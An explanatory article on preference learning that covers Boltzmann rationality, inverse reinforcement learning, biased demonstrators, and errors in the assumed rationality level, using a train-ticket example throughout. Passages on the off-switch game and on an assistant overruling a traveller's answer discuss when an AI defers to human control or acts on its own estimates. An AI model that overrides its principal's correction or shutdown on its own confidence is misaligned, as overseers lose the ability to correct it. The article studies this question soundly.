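# Learning human preferences from noisy or imperfectly rational behaviour, and when an assistant should ask instead of act

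## What is the assistant trying to learn, and what can it do while it is unsure?

Preference learning is the study of how a machine can work out what a person wants from what that person does. The problem comes up wherever software acts on someone's behalf, such as when it books a journey, files documents or drives a car. People seldom write down everything they care about, and usually could not, so an assistant has to infer the rest from what its user clicked, bought, corrected or put up with.

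That evidence contains mistakes, because people hurry, misread timetables and keep up habits that no longer suit them. An assistant that treats every mistake as a preference will act on preferences the user doesn't have, and one that dismisses every odd choice as a mistake will learn nothing from those choices. The user still needs a ticket in the meantime, so the assistant has to act on its guess, wait or ask. Which it should do depends on how good the guess is, and that depends on what the assistant assumes about human error.

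### Goals as numbers

An assistant is about to take over buying a traveller's train tickets, but it does not know whether the traveller wants the fast train or the cheap one. The traveller is the *principal*, the person whose goals the assistant should serve. The usual way to write down what a principal wants is a *reward function*, a rule R that gives each outcome a number, higher for better. If the traveller wants the fast train, R(fast) = 1 and R(cheap) = 0, and if the traveller wants the cheap one, the numbers are swapped. The assistant starts by giving each of these two reward functions a probability of one half.

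A *policy*, π(a | s), gives the probability that someone takes action a in situation s. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by trial and reward, starts from a reward function and searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) starts from observed behaviour, called *demonstrations*, and looks for the reward function that explains it. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, whose papers supply much of the theory here, told the podcast host Daniel Filan that IRL is roughly the opposite of planning, which turns a reward function into a course of action.

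In the simplest version the person never errs, so the algorithm looks for an R under which the action a that it saw is at least as good as every alternative b:

R(a) ≥ R(b) for every b

When an action's consequences follow over many steps, its *value* replaces its immediate reward. The value, often written Q, is the immediate reward plus the reward the person can expect afterwards.

This condition is weak, because a reward function that gives zero to everything satisfies it whatever the person does. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) explains that multiple reward functions still fit the same behaviour under each of the common assumptions about how people err.

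Once an assistant has learned a person's reward function, it still has to decide how to use it, and copying the person is only one way to help, often a poor one. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of morning coffee. A robot that watches someone head for the coffee machine every day can infer that coffee is rewarding, but nobody wants the robot to get coffee for itself. It should try to increase the person's reward, which may mean doing something the person never did, such as having the cup ready.

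### From one choice to a belief

An assistant that allows for error cannot simply strike out the reward functions that fail the test above. It needs to shift probability between them, and the tool for that is Bayes' rule:

P(R | choice) = P(choice | R) × P(R) / P(choice)

The assistant takes the probability it gave R before the choice, multiplies it by the chance that a person with that reward function would have chosen this way, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. In this literature, "belief" just means the resulting probability. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) describes an assistant that updates its beliefs about a user's goal this way after each user action.

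The assistant's inferences depend on P(choice | R), its model of how wants turn into behaviour. If it assumes the traveller never makes mistakes, a single fast ticket raises its belief in "fast" from 0.5 to 1. If the traveller buys a cheap ticket the next day, the assistant can't update its belief, because the two purchases together have zero probability under either reward function. Real people buy both kinds of ticket, so the model has to allow for mistakes.

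The standard way of leaving room is the *Boltzmann model*:

P(a | R) = exp(β × R(a)) / sum over all options b of exp(β × R(b))

The better an option is, the more likely the person is to pick it, and the number β, the *rationality level*, sets how strongly reward affects the choice. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows towards infinity the probability of picking the best option approaches 1. In between, the person makes mistakes, but those that lose more reward are rarer. At β = 1, a traveller choosing between two trains takes the wrong one 27% of the time if the mistake loses 1 unit of reward, and 5% of the time if it loses 3. The formula uses only the product of β and the reward, so a value of β means little without a fixed unit of reward.

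With rewards of 1 and 0, the traveller picks the preferred train with probability exp(β) / (exp(β) + 1). If the assistant sees the traveller buy one fast ticket, it assigns that same probability to "fast" being the traveller's preference, because it started from even odds.

| β | Same traveller, inverted notation | Odds of picking the preferred train | Belief in "fast" after one fast ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
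| 0.2 | 5 | 1.2 to 1 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 20 to 1 | 0.95 |

The ticket is the same in every row. The assistant's assumption about the traveller makes all the difference between near-ignorance and near-certainty.

The second column is included because papers use conflicting notation. Here, as in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022), a high β means a careful chooser. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) divides by β instead of multiplying, so β = 0 describes a perfectly rational person and infinite β a random one. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) uses the same convention. Fern and colleagues write K and call it a temperature constant, but a larger K in their formula means better choices, whereas a higher temperature in physics means more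 disorder. Readers comparing results across papers can identify the convention by checking what happens when the parameter is zero.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives one argument for this formula. Suppose all you know about someone is that they settle for "good enough", meaning that their choices fall short of the best by a certain average amount. Many patterns of choice fit that description. The Boltzmann pattern is the most random of them, so it assumes the least beyond what you know. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026), which calls the formula the default model of random choice in reinforcement learning, points out that adding an irrelevant option doesn't change the relative odds of the others. If the railway adds a sleeper service that our traveller has no use for, the odds of fast against cheap stay the same. A cruder model, in which the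 person picks the best option most of the time and otherwise picks at random, lacks this property.

These arguments support the formula as a sensible default, but neither shows that people behave this way. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) raises the main worry, which is that the formula is usually read as treating every departure from the person's true reward as noise, with no *systematic bias*. A traveller who always underestimates how tedious the slow train will be errs in the same direction each time, so watching more journeys will not average out the error. A fixed β also doesn't describe somebody who is still finding out what they like. To cover that case, *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) has to add a separate assumption that the person's own estimate of the rewards improves over time.

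The formula is also used in one of the main methods for training AI systems, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare outputs of a model, and an algorithm fits a reward function to their comparisons. Further training then pushes the model towards outputs that score well on that reward function. Each comparison is a choice between two options, like the traveller's, and the usual formula for it, the Bradley-Terry model, is the Boltzmann model with two options. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the common form amounts to setting β to 1 for everybody, which is the middle row of the table.

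### Four things to do with an uncertain belief

Say that β is 1, the assistant's belief in "fast" stands at 0.73, and the traveller has a journey tomorrow.

The assistant can act on its best guess and buy the fast ticket. It expects this to earn 0.73 on average, compared with 1 if it knew the answer, so the expected loss from acting now is 0.27. With a belief of 0.95, the loss would be 0.05. Both losses scale with the stakes. A 27% chance of error is a nuisance when buying a train ticket but may be intolerable when buying a house.

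The assistant can also keep watching, letting the traveller buy tomorrow's ticket unaided to get a second observation. Another fast ticket would raise its belief to 0.88, and a cheap one would lower it back to 0.5. Watching requires nothing extra of the traveller, but the traveller goes without help in the meantime, possibly for a long time if their choices are erratic. At β = 0.2, fifteen fast tickets carry exactly as much evidence as a single one at β = 3. Some assistants have to keep watching by design. Those of Fern and colleagues typically have a "do nothing" action, and the simple scoring rule that picks their actions often selects it when the user's goal is still very unclear.

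A third option is to ask. The assistant uses Bayes' rule to update on the reply, as it would on a purchase, but gives the reply its own rationality level. Ghosal and colleagues stress that this level need not match the one for other behaviour, since answering a simple comparison can be much easier than demonstrating a task well. A question takes the traveller's time and attention, and the answer may still be wrong. The benefit of asking is the *value of information*, the expected gain from deciding after the answer instead of before it.

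Finally, it can *defer* by putting the choice to the traveller and doing whatever the traveller says. To the traveller this may look just like being asked, but the assistant treats an unexpected answer differently. Suppose it had assumed β = 3, so that one fast ticket brought its belief to 0.95. It asks anyway, and the traveller, distracted (β = 1, say), answers "cheap". An assistant that weighs the answer lowers its belief to 0.88 and still buys the fast ticket, while one that defers buys the cheap ticket.

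By the assistant's own estimates, overruling the traveller's answer served the traveller better than deferring to it. But those estimates assume that β is 3. If the traveller had bought the first ticket almost at random, at β = 0.2, the correct belief after hearing "cheap" would be 0.31, and the assistant that overruled the answer would have bought the wrong ticket with great confidence. The principal is exposed to errors in the assistant's model when it weighs their answer, and to their own errors when it defers.

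Deferring is not always the cautious choice. In the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot can act at once, propose an action and wait for the person to allow or stop it, or switch itself off. Proposing and waiting defers to the person, which works well when the person judges well. Their counterexample is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool with no one else in the car. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and the toddler has little idea what the big red button does, so it would be irresponsible for the car to let the toddler decide.

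### Where these ideas come from

The oldest strand is the theory of the value of information, which *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (2026) traces back at least to David Blackwell's work on comparing experiments by how far they reduce expected loss. *The value of conceptual knowledge* (2025) credits Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer (1961) and Ronald Howard (1966) with defining this value as the difference between a decision-maker's expected payoff with and without the information. In *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, Raiffa and Schlaifer wanted practical methods for the economics of sampling, where each extra observation costs money and may not change the decision. An assistant's question to a user has the same structure, except that the unknown quantity is the user's goal.

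Inferring the goal has a separate history. Ghosal and colleagues trace the idea of recovering an objective from optimal behaviour to Rudolf Kalman's 1964 work in control theory. It entered AI as inverse reinforcement learning in 2000 with Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal. Within about a decade, several groups with different motives had replaced that assumption with the Boltzmann model. In all this work, the machine inferred the goal by watching, and helped only afterwards, if at all.

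Fern and colleagues combined inferring a user's goal with helping to achieve it. Their assistant sees the state of the world and the user's actions but not the goal. It takes turns with the user, choosing the action that will help most given its current belief. In one test, people moved through a grid of 49 squares to fetch wood, food or gold, and had to open a door to enter each new square. The assistant tried to open the right door first. Two versions of it saved users 55% and 51% of their actions on average. Opening doors at random would have saved 25%, and an assistant that knew the goal would have saved 78%, so simple inference from a few moves achieved a good part of the possible saving. However, the task suited the assistant, because people find it easy to walk towards a known target and opening the wrong door did no harm. The assistant's basic scoring rule also assumed that all doubt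 about the goal would vanish after the next step, so it had no reason to take an action just to learn something. Looking a few steps ahead could correct for this, but would need much more computing time.

That earlier work treated the user as part of the environment, with fixed habits that gave clues to their preferences. In 2016, "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning", by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, made the person a second player in what researchers now call an *assistance game*. The person and the machine share one reward function, but only the person knows what it is. This gives the person a reason to act differently than they would alone, because a choice that is slightly worse today can show the assistant what to buy tomorrow.

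## What do noisy or biased choices reveal about a goal?

How often a person makes mistakes can indicate how strong their preference is. A traveller who buys a ticket for the wrong train every week probably has a weaker preference about which train to take than one who almost never does. But an assistant can only infer this by making some assumptions about what causes the mistakes.

### Four kinds of traveller

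Suppose the fast train is better for the traveller than the cheap one by a gap of either 1 or 3 units of reward. The assistant could make any of these assumptions about how the traveller buys tickets:

- The traveller chooses perfectly and always buys the better ticket.
- The traveller buys the wrong ticket 10% of the time, however much is at stake.
- The traveller makes Boltzmann errors with β = 1, so that wrong tickets become rarer as the gap grows.
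- The traveller makes the same Boltzmann errors but also has a systematic bias, and underestimates the tedium of the slow, cheap train by 2 units. A fast train that is really better by 1 then looks worse by 1.

| Assumption | Share of fast tickets if fast is better by 1 | Share if fast is better by 3 | Belief in "fast" after one fast ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect choice | 100% | 100% | 1 |
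| Fixed 10% errors | 90% | 90% | 0.90 |
| Boltzmann errors | 73% | 95% | 0.73 |
| Boltzmann errors plus bias | 27% | 73% | 0.85 |

The last column starts from even odds between "fast is better by 1" and "cheap is better by 1". Buying a fast ticket is stronger evidence that fast is better when the biased traveller does it than when the unbiased Boltzmann traveller does, because the biased traveller bought it despite a bias towards cheap ones. A cheap ticket from the biased traveller should lower the probability that fast is better only from 0.5 to 0.43, whereas one from the unbiased traveller would lower it to 0.27.

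The assumptions differ more when the assistant sees many tickets. If the person always chooses the better train, the assistant learns nothing from the hundredth ticket that it didn't learn from the first. If the person errs at a fixed rate of 10%, a hundred tickets leave almost no doubt about which train is better, but the assistant can't learn how much better, because about 90% of the tickets will be for the better train however large the difference is. Under the Boltzmann assumption, that share depends on the size of the difference, so the assistant can estimate the difference from the share.

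It can do the same for the biased traveller if it knows about the bias. When it sees 73% fast tickets, it infers an apparent gap of 1 and adds the 2 that the bias removed. If it doesn't know about the bias and sees 27% fast tickets, it wrongly concludes that the traveller prefers the cheap train, and more data makes it more confident.

### From error rates to strength of preference

If p is the share of choices that go to the better of two options, the Boltzmann model implies that the odds p / (1 − p) equal exp(β × gap). Taking logarithms gives the gap:

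gap = ln(p / (1 − p)) / β

At β = 1, a share of 73% means odds of 2.7 to 1 and a gap of 1, while a share of 95% means odds of about 20 to 1 and a gap of 3. If an assistant's value for β is off by some factor, its estimate of the strength of the preference is off by the same factor.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They studied *identifiability*, which is whether unlimited data of a given kind would settle which reward function is the true one. They found that a person's comparisons between pairs of short stretches of behaviour carry more information if the person makes Boltzmann errors with a known β than if the person never errs. Error-free comparisons can't distinguish a reward function from the same function multiplied by ten. In some decision problems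 they also can't rule out a function that changes the sizes of the rewards unevenly, as long as it keeps them in order and leaves zero at zero. With the Boltzmann errors, unlimited comparisons determine the reward of every step that can actually occur.

The strength of a preference matters when there is risk. Suppose the fast journey has a reward of 1, being stranded overnight has a reward of 0, and the slow journey has a reward x somewhere in between. If the fast connection strands the traveller 30% of the time, the assistant should take the slow train only when x is above 0.7. Perfect choices between the three certain outcomes reveal their order but not x. If the person also chooses perfectly between gambles, those choices reveal the order of the gambles, which narrows down x. Someone who accepts a 30% risk of being stranded over the slow train but refuses a 40% risk has shown that x is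 between about 0.6 and 0.7.

This loss can change what an assistant should do. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proves that, if people judge each stretch of behaviour by its total reward, there are problems in which two reward functions produce the same error-free preferences but call for different behaviour.

All of this depends heavily on the Boltzmann formula being exactly right and on having unlimited data. Skalse and colleagues note both conditions, and add that many other kinds of noise would not reveal how strong a preference is. Real records are also short. At β = 1, someone with a gap of 5 picks the worse option about once in 150 choices, and someone with a gap of 7 about once in 1,100, so no assistant is likely to see enough train ticket purchases to tell them apart.

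With limited data, noisy choices can make it harder to learn a goal. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) uses simulated teachers who compare clips of simulated robots walking or handling objects. One teacher is perfect, one makes Boltzmann errors at β = 1, one gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, and one is short-sighted and puts more weight on the end of each clip. Two leading learning algorithms did fairly well when the answers were correct, but often did badly with the Boltzmann teacher and the teacher who was wrong 10% of the time. They struggled with the Boltzmann teacher even though both algorithms assume Boltzmann errors.

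### Slips, misjudgements and bad plans

The evidence on human choices favours the error models in which errors depend on the stakes. *Stochastic heuristics for decisions under risk and uncertainty* (Spiliopoulos and Hertwig, 2024) reviews work showing that people choose more consistently when they have a stronger preference. It also cites studies which found that Boltzmann-type formulas, or close relatives, account for human choices better than a fixed error rate.

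Some errors happen at the same rate whatever the options are, though. These are slips, in which a person makes the right decision but carries it out wrongly, for instance by pressing the wrong key. The review *Noise in Cognition* (Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) separates slips from noise in the thinking that leads to the decision. When two gambles had similar average payoffs, people who saw the same pair a second time reversed their choice about 25% of the time. When one gamble was plainly better, two studies found inconsistent choices only 2% and 5% of the time. Slips alone would have produced the same rate in both cases.

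They also describe an experiment that gave people exactly the same trials more than once, to separate random error from error that recurs. People had to combine several clues into a prediction. About two thirds of their departures from the best possible inference were random, and the rest were systematic. The proportion will differ elsewhere, but even in this simple task, a model that included only random error would have missed the systematic part.

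Slips limit how strong a preference an assistant can infer from error rates. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), an early demonstration of training from human comparisons, accounts for this by combining the Boltzmann formula with a 10% chance that the person answers at random. Half of those random answers are right by luck, so the error rate never falls below 5%. If people behave like this, an assistant that ignores slips will interpret 95% agreement as a gap of 3, even when the true gap is 30.

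A deeper problem is that error rates also depend on how easy a difference is to see. In one pair of gambles that Sanborn and colleagues use as an illustration, the first gives a 15% chance of £30 and a 10% chance of £10, and the second gives a 10% chance of £30 and a 15% chance of £10. The first is worth only £1 more on average, but people rarely make mistakes on pairs like this because the comparison is easy. An assistant that inferred strength of preference from their low error rate would conclude that they care a great deal about that £1.

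Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, worries about the opposite case, where a difference matters but is hard to see. Suppose reviewers split almost evenly between two chatbot answers. The answers may be about equally good, or one may contain a serious error that few reviewers had time to find. The Boltzmann formula gives a small gap in reward in both cases.

Xing shows that uneven attention can reverse a ranking. In one example, answers A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Reviewers pick A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time, and B over C 88% of the time, because C's faults stand out next to B. The majority is right about every pair, but an algorithm that fits one score to each answer, using equal numbers of comparisons, ranks B above A because B's margin over C raises its score. More votes would not correct this. Xing also proves that choice frequencies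 alone cannot separate reward from attention and from default tendencies, such as a habit of picking whichever answer comes first.

Votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two chatbots, are inconsistent in the way uneven attention would produce. For chatbots A, B and C, the apparent gap between A and C differs from the sum of the gaps between A and B and between B and C by more than chance would explain, so no single set of scores fits the votes. Voters with different tastes could cause the same pattern, so it is only suggestive evidence for Xing's explanation.

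Some mistakes come from poor planning rather than from slips or misjudged values. In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) showed people animations of a character moving through a maze to collect one of three gems, some of them behind locked doors. Each key works once. In one animation, two doors block the way to the red gem, and the character uses its only key on the first door instead of collecting two more keys beforehand. It then gets stuck at the second door.

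As soon as the first door opened, the 18 human observers recognised that the character wanted the red gem, although they could see that it would never reach it. A Boltzmann model instead rated the yellow gem as more likely, since it was the only one the character could still reach without a key. That model assumes that the character plans perfectly and only sometimes takes a wrong step, so it cannot account for a character that walks confidently into a dead end. A model with short-sighted planning and occasional slips came much closer to the human judgements, with a correlation of 0.87 across 16 animations. In a second experiment, a character stacked lettered blocks to spell a word. When it produced "paer", human observers saw a misspelt "pear", while the Boltzmann model rated "reap" as more likely, which takes fewer moves to spell from there.

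Models that included only slips did slightly better than the richer model on mazes where the only mistakes were a few false steps. The experiments also used mistakes that the experimenters scripted, and they measured how well a model matches human observers. They still show that the type of error affects both which goal an observer should infer and how confident the observer should be.

### When a bias reveals more than good judgement

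In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found that an assistant can learn more from a principal who sometimes errs than from one who never does, although they had expected the opposite.

They needed a way to produce many biases in the same mathematical form, and started from the *Bellman equation*, which describes perfect planning over many steps:

V(s) = max over a of [ sum over s' of P(s' | s, a) × ( r(s, a, s') + γ × V(s') ) ]

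V(s) is the value of being in situation s, assuming the best action is taken. An action a can lead to different situations s', each with a probability P. Each outcome is worth its immediate reward r plus the value of being in s', which a discount factor γ shrinks slightly. The action's value is the sum of these outcomes weighted by their probabilities, and V(s) is the highest value among the available actions. Because V appears on both sides of the equation, a computer starts from a guess and applies the equation repeatedly until the values stop changing.

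A perfect planner acts on those values. Chan and colleagues made imperfect planners by altering one part of the equation at a time.

| Part altered | Bias | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| max | Boltzmann errors | Sometimes picks a worse action |
| P | Illusion of control | Misjudges how much outcomes depend on luck |
| P | Optimism or pessimism | Overrates the chance of good or of bad outcomes |
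| r | Prospect bias | Feels large gains and losses less than in proportion, and weighs losses differently from gains |
| r + γ × V(s') | Extremal bias | Cares about the best moment instead of the total |
| γ, or the number of steps ahead | Short-sightedness, in three versions | Gives too much weight to rewards that come soon |

Each bias has a parameter that sets its strength, from mild to extreme. The first test used 20 randomly generated decision problems, each with 10 situations and 2 actions. Three of the situations carried rewards, each with 4 possible values, which gives 64 candidate reward functions. A simulated person with one of these reward functions and one of the biases acted for 3, 15 or 30 steps. The assistant observed the person's actions and updated its belief about the reward function by Bayes' rule. It knew the type of bias and its exact strength.

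The researchers scored the assistant by *log loss*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it finally gave to the true reward function, so lower is better. An assistant that is certain of the true function scores 0, and one that spreads its probability evenly over all 64 candidates scores 4.16.

Every bias except prospect bias had at least one setting at which the assistant learned more than it did from a perfect planner. The advantage grew with more steps of behaviour. At 30 steps the best teacher was a strong optimist, followed by someone who treats all possible outcomes of an action as almost equally likely, then a Boltzmann chooser with β = 10. But the assistant learned less at many other settings, especially extreme ones, and the comparison uses only the best setting for each bias, so the result doesn't show that bias usually helps.

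The explanation uses *mutual information*, which here measures how much seeing a person's behaviour reduces uncertainty about their reward function. Behaviour can only reduce this uncertainty if people with different reward functions behave differently. A perfect planner's behaviour often reveals little about their goal, because the same course of action is best for many different goals.

Chan and colleagues prove this with a small example. One action earns a whole number of units, 1 or more, and the other earns nothing. A perfect chooser always takes the first action, so the assistant learns nothing about the number. A Boltzmann chooser takes it more often the more it earns, so each number has its own frequency, and an assistant that could watch for long enough would learn the number exactly. As in the traveller example, the noisy choices show how strong the preference is.

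A bias that isn't random can also have this effect. In a simulated driving test, a driver wants to move into the right-hand lane, between two slower cars, while keeping up speed. Each driver gives speed one of four possible weights. Those who plan 7 steps ahead all merge between the two cars in much the same way. Among those who plan only 3 or 5 steps ahead, the ones who care enough about speed try to overtake the front car by going off the road, while the others merge.

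The assistant began with four equally likely weights, an uncertainty of 1.39 in log loss. Watching the 7-step drivers reduced this uncertainty by 0.004, the 5-step drivers by 0.56, and the 3-step drivers by 0.70. The last reduction is about what the answer to one well-chosen yes-or-no question would give, because leaving the road effectively showed that a short-sighted driver cared a lot about speed.

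Acting on a bias leaves the principal worse off, and what the assistant learns from it helps the principal only if it leads to better assistance. Chan and colleagues nevertheless suggest that people might train themselves to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot, though they say the idea would need testing with real users.

### Treating a biased person as merely noisy

In those tests the assistant knew the bias exactly. Chan and colleagues then examined what happens if the assistant makes the standard assumption that the person is a Boltzmann chooser, with β = 10, when the person has one of the other biases.

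The assistant did much worse. In some cases its final belief was worse than the even spread it started from. For example, an assistant that watches a biased person and becomes confident in the wrong reward function may give the true one a probability of 0.001. Its log loss is then 6.9, compared with 4.16 if it had ignored the person's behaviour. The harm from using the wrong model was also far larger than the differences between biases when the model was right.

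One of their examples uses a small grid with one reward nearby and another further away. A short-sighted person heads for the near reward because they don't look enough steps ahead to consider the far one. A Boltzmann chooser would only do that if the near reward were not much smaller than the far one, so an assistant that models the person this way concludes that it isn't much smaller, even though the person never compared the two.

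A rough model of the bias was often enough. In many cases, an assistant that knew the type of bias but had the wrong parameter value still did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann errors. It even helped to assume the wrong form of short-sightedness, such as a steep discount on the future when the person really looked a fixed number of steps ahead. The researchers acknowledge that an assistant still needs a precise model to learn more from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one.

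All of this evidence comes from simulation, and Chan and colleagues give two reasons. Experimenters can't assign a bias to a volunteer, since real people have a mixture of biases, some still undiscovered. They also can't look up a volunteer's true reward function to check the assistant's answer. Asking volunteers what they want wouldn't solve this, because the same biases may affect what they report. Simulation provides a known right answer, but it doesn't show how common the helpful biases are among real people, or whether an assistant could ever know someone's biases well enough to use them.

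### Errors that repeat

Another weakness of the Boltzmann model is that, in its usual form, it treats each decision as independent of earlier ones. Under the model, a person who takes a slightly longer route to work on Monday is no more likely to take it on Tuesday. But people have habits, and Sanborn and colleagues report that even the noise in people's estimates in laboratory tasks is related from one trial to the next.

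Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, keep the Boltzmann formula but apply it to whole policies instead of single decisions:

P(π) is proportional to exp(β × J(π))

Here J(π) is the expected total reward from following policy π. As before, better policies are more likely than worse ones, but each person sticks to one policy. The assistant starts with this distribution over policies and updates it by Bayes' rule as it watches the person. Computing the distribution exactly is impractical, so Laidlaw and Dragan approximate it with a neural network that takes a string of random numbers as an extra input. Each string produces one consistent way of behaving.

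In the paper's example, someone can walk to work by three routes. Route B is the shortest, but the person takes route A for four days. If the assistant already knows that the person wants a short walk, the usual Boltzmann model still predicts route B for day five, as confidently as on day one, while the policy version predicts route A.

They tested the idea by predicting players' next actions from the play so far in recordings of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup. The usual Boltzmann model did no better than random guessing in any of three kitchen layouts. The policy version did nearly as well as a model trained on recordings of other people playing the same layouts, although it was not trained on any human play beforehand and had to adapt within a game of about three minutes.

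The comparison partly reflects how well each model predicts standing still, which is what the player did in most of the recorded moments. When Laidlaw and Dragan removed those moments, the usual Boltzmann model improved but still predicted less accurately than the other two. They also used each model of the human player to train artificial partners for the game. The partners based on the policy version scored better in all three layouts, but they played with a simulated human rather than a real one.

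In these tests the goal was known, and Laidlaw and Dragan leave the inference of unknown goals to future work. But their model implies that repeated choices can be weaker evidence of a goal than the usual Boltzmann model assumes. Suppose the assistant doesn't know whether the person prefers route A or route B, starts from even odds, and assumes a gap of 1 and β = 1. Under the usual Boltzmann model, four days on route A count as four separate pieces of evidence and raise the assistant's belief in A to 0.98. Now suppose the person chose one route at the start, with the same 73% chance of choosing the better one, and has walked it ever since. All four days then reflect a single decision, and the belief should stay at 0.73 however long the assistant watches. To learn more, the assistant would need to ask the person or see them make a choice that the habit doesn't affect.

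## What happens when the assistant's model of the person is wrong?

An assistant that counts a four-day habit as four separate decisions has the wrong model of the person. Researchers call this *misspecification*, and no assistant can avoid it entirely. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a full account of how people's preferences lead to their behaviour would answer many of the main questions in cognitive science and psychology. The practical question is whether a nearly right model leads to nearly right conclusions.

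The simplest modelling error to study is a wrong β, where the person makes Boltzmann errors but is more or less careful than the assistant assumes.

### Why it is safer to guess β too low

Either the fast train or the cheap one is better for the traveller by 1, with equal probability. The assistant sees the traveller buy one ticket and updates its belief about which train is better, using a β that may differ from the traveller's.

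| Traveller's β | Assumed β | Belief that the train bought is the better one | How often it is the better one | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 55% | 0.69 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 0.95 | 55% | 1.40 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.95 | 95% | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 95% | 0.61 |

If the assistant mistakes a careless traveller for a careful one, its log loss is 1.40, which is worse than the 0.69 it would have had by ignoring the ticket. If it mistakes a careful traveller for a careless one, it learns less from the ticket than it could, but still learns something, and it picks the same train as it would have with the right β. This extra caution does the traveller no harm when the assistant has to buy a ticket straight away, but with more time it might ask an unnecessary question.

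Ghosal and colleagues explain the asymmetry with three propositions. One is that if the person always picks the best option, the true reward function fits their choices at least as well as any other, whatever β the assistant assumes. The proof omits a necessary condition, because a reward function that makes the chosen option better by 3 always fits a single choice more closely than one that makes it better by 1, even if the second is the true one. But when there are two options, a low β never turns a correct choice into evidence that the other option is better.

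Another proposition is that the assistant becomes more confident as its assumed β rises, whether or not the person chose well. The last concerns mistakes. If the person's choice is worse than the best option by some loss, then

P(choice | true R) ≤ exp(−assumed β × loss)

A mistake that loses 1 unit has a probability of at most 0.37 if the assistant assumes β = 1, 0.05 if it assumes 3, and 0.00005 if it assumes 10. If the assumed β is high enough, a single mistake makes the assistant almost rule out the true reward function.

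### Measuring β

Many systems fix β at 1 or some other value. Ghosal and colleagues tested whether measuring β helps. To calibrate it, they gave the person a known reward function, asked for feedback as if that were the person's own goal, and chose the β that made this feedback most probable. They used four known reward functions, with five pieces of feedback on each. The assistant then had to infer a new reward function from five pieces of feedback about it.

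In the simulations, a person moves through a 10 × 10 grid of coloured squares towards a goal in one corner. Each of the four colours has its own reward, and the assistant considers 1,000 possible reward functions. The person gives feedback by demonstrating a route, comparing two routes, or stopping a robot partway along its route. The researchers scored the assistant by its *regret*, which is 0 if acting on the inferred reward function works as well as acting on the true one, and 1 if it works no better than moving at random.

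When the simulated people made Boltzmann errors, calibration estimated β with an average error of about 0.05, and the assistant did about as well as one that knew the true value. An assistant that assumed β = 1 did much worse with people whose choices were very noisy. With people who were more careful than β = 1 implies, its regret hardly changed, although its estimates of the individual rewards were less accurate.

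Calibration also helped with some people whom no value of β describes correctly. For simulated people who were both short-sighted and fixated on the best moment of a route, regret was 0.37 with β = 1 and 0.11 with the measured β. An assistant with an exact model of both biases had a regret of 0.05, but the standard errors were around 0.1, so 0.11 and 0.05 are hard to tell apart. Measuring β did not help with optimists and pessimists. The β that suited them under one reward function often didn't suit them under another, and when the bias was strong, their behaviour fitted every candidate reward function about equally badly.

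The researchers then ran a study with seven people aged 21 to 58. Each person gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five assigned reward functions. The demonstrations were deliberately hard: the marker that people steered moved six times a second and kept sliding in its last direction if they didn't press a key in time. Participants could take as long as they liked over the comparisons. For each reward function, the researchers measured β from the same person's feedback on the other four, which gave 35 trials.

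Measuring β improved what the assistant learned from demonstrations, compared with assuming β = 1 (p = 0.02). It made no clear difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was clearest when the assistant could choose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001). These p-values probably overstate the evidence, because the 35 trials came from only seven people. The experimenters also gave the participants goals to pursue, and an assistant can't usually give its user a practice goal. Ghosal and colleagues suggest that the assistant could instead estimate β while the goal is still unknown, but they didn't test this.

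### β also affects what to ask for

Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations reveal more than comparisons when β is high but less when β is low, even if the person is equally careful with both. Demonstrations can reveal more because the person picks one route out of all possible routes instead of one out of two.

Many of the possible routes reveal little about the person's goal, and someone who chooses almost at random will probably demonstrate one of those. The assistant can instead ask the person to compare two routes that differ in a way that matters. But it has to guess which difference to ask about, and if the person cares about neither option, the answer is worthless. A careful demonstrator avoids this problem by showing the assistant what they care about.

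Guessing a low β is a safe way to interpret an answer, but an assistant that chooses its own questions also needs to know which kinds of answer are more reliable. In one simulation, β was 0.1 for demonstrations, 1 for stopping the robot and 10 for comparisons. An assistant that assumed 1 for everything underestimated how reliable the comparisons were, and did worse mainly because it asked for the wrong kind of feedback. In another simulation, the assistant assumed 10 for everything when the true values were all 1 or less, and it lost more by misreading the feedback than by asking for the wrong kind. The simulations didn't count the time or effort that each kind of feedback takes, which would also affect which kind to ask for.

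### Does a small error in the model stay small?

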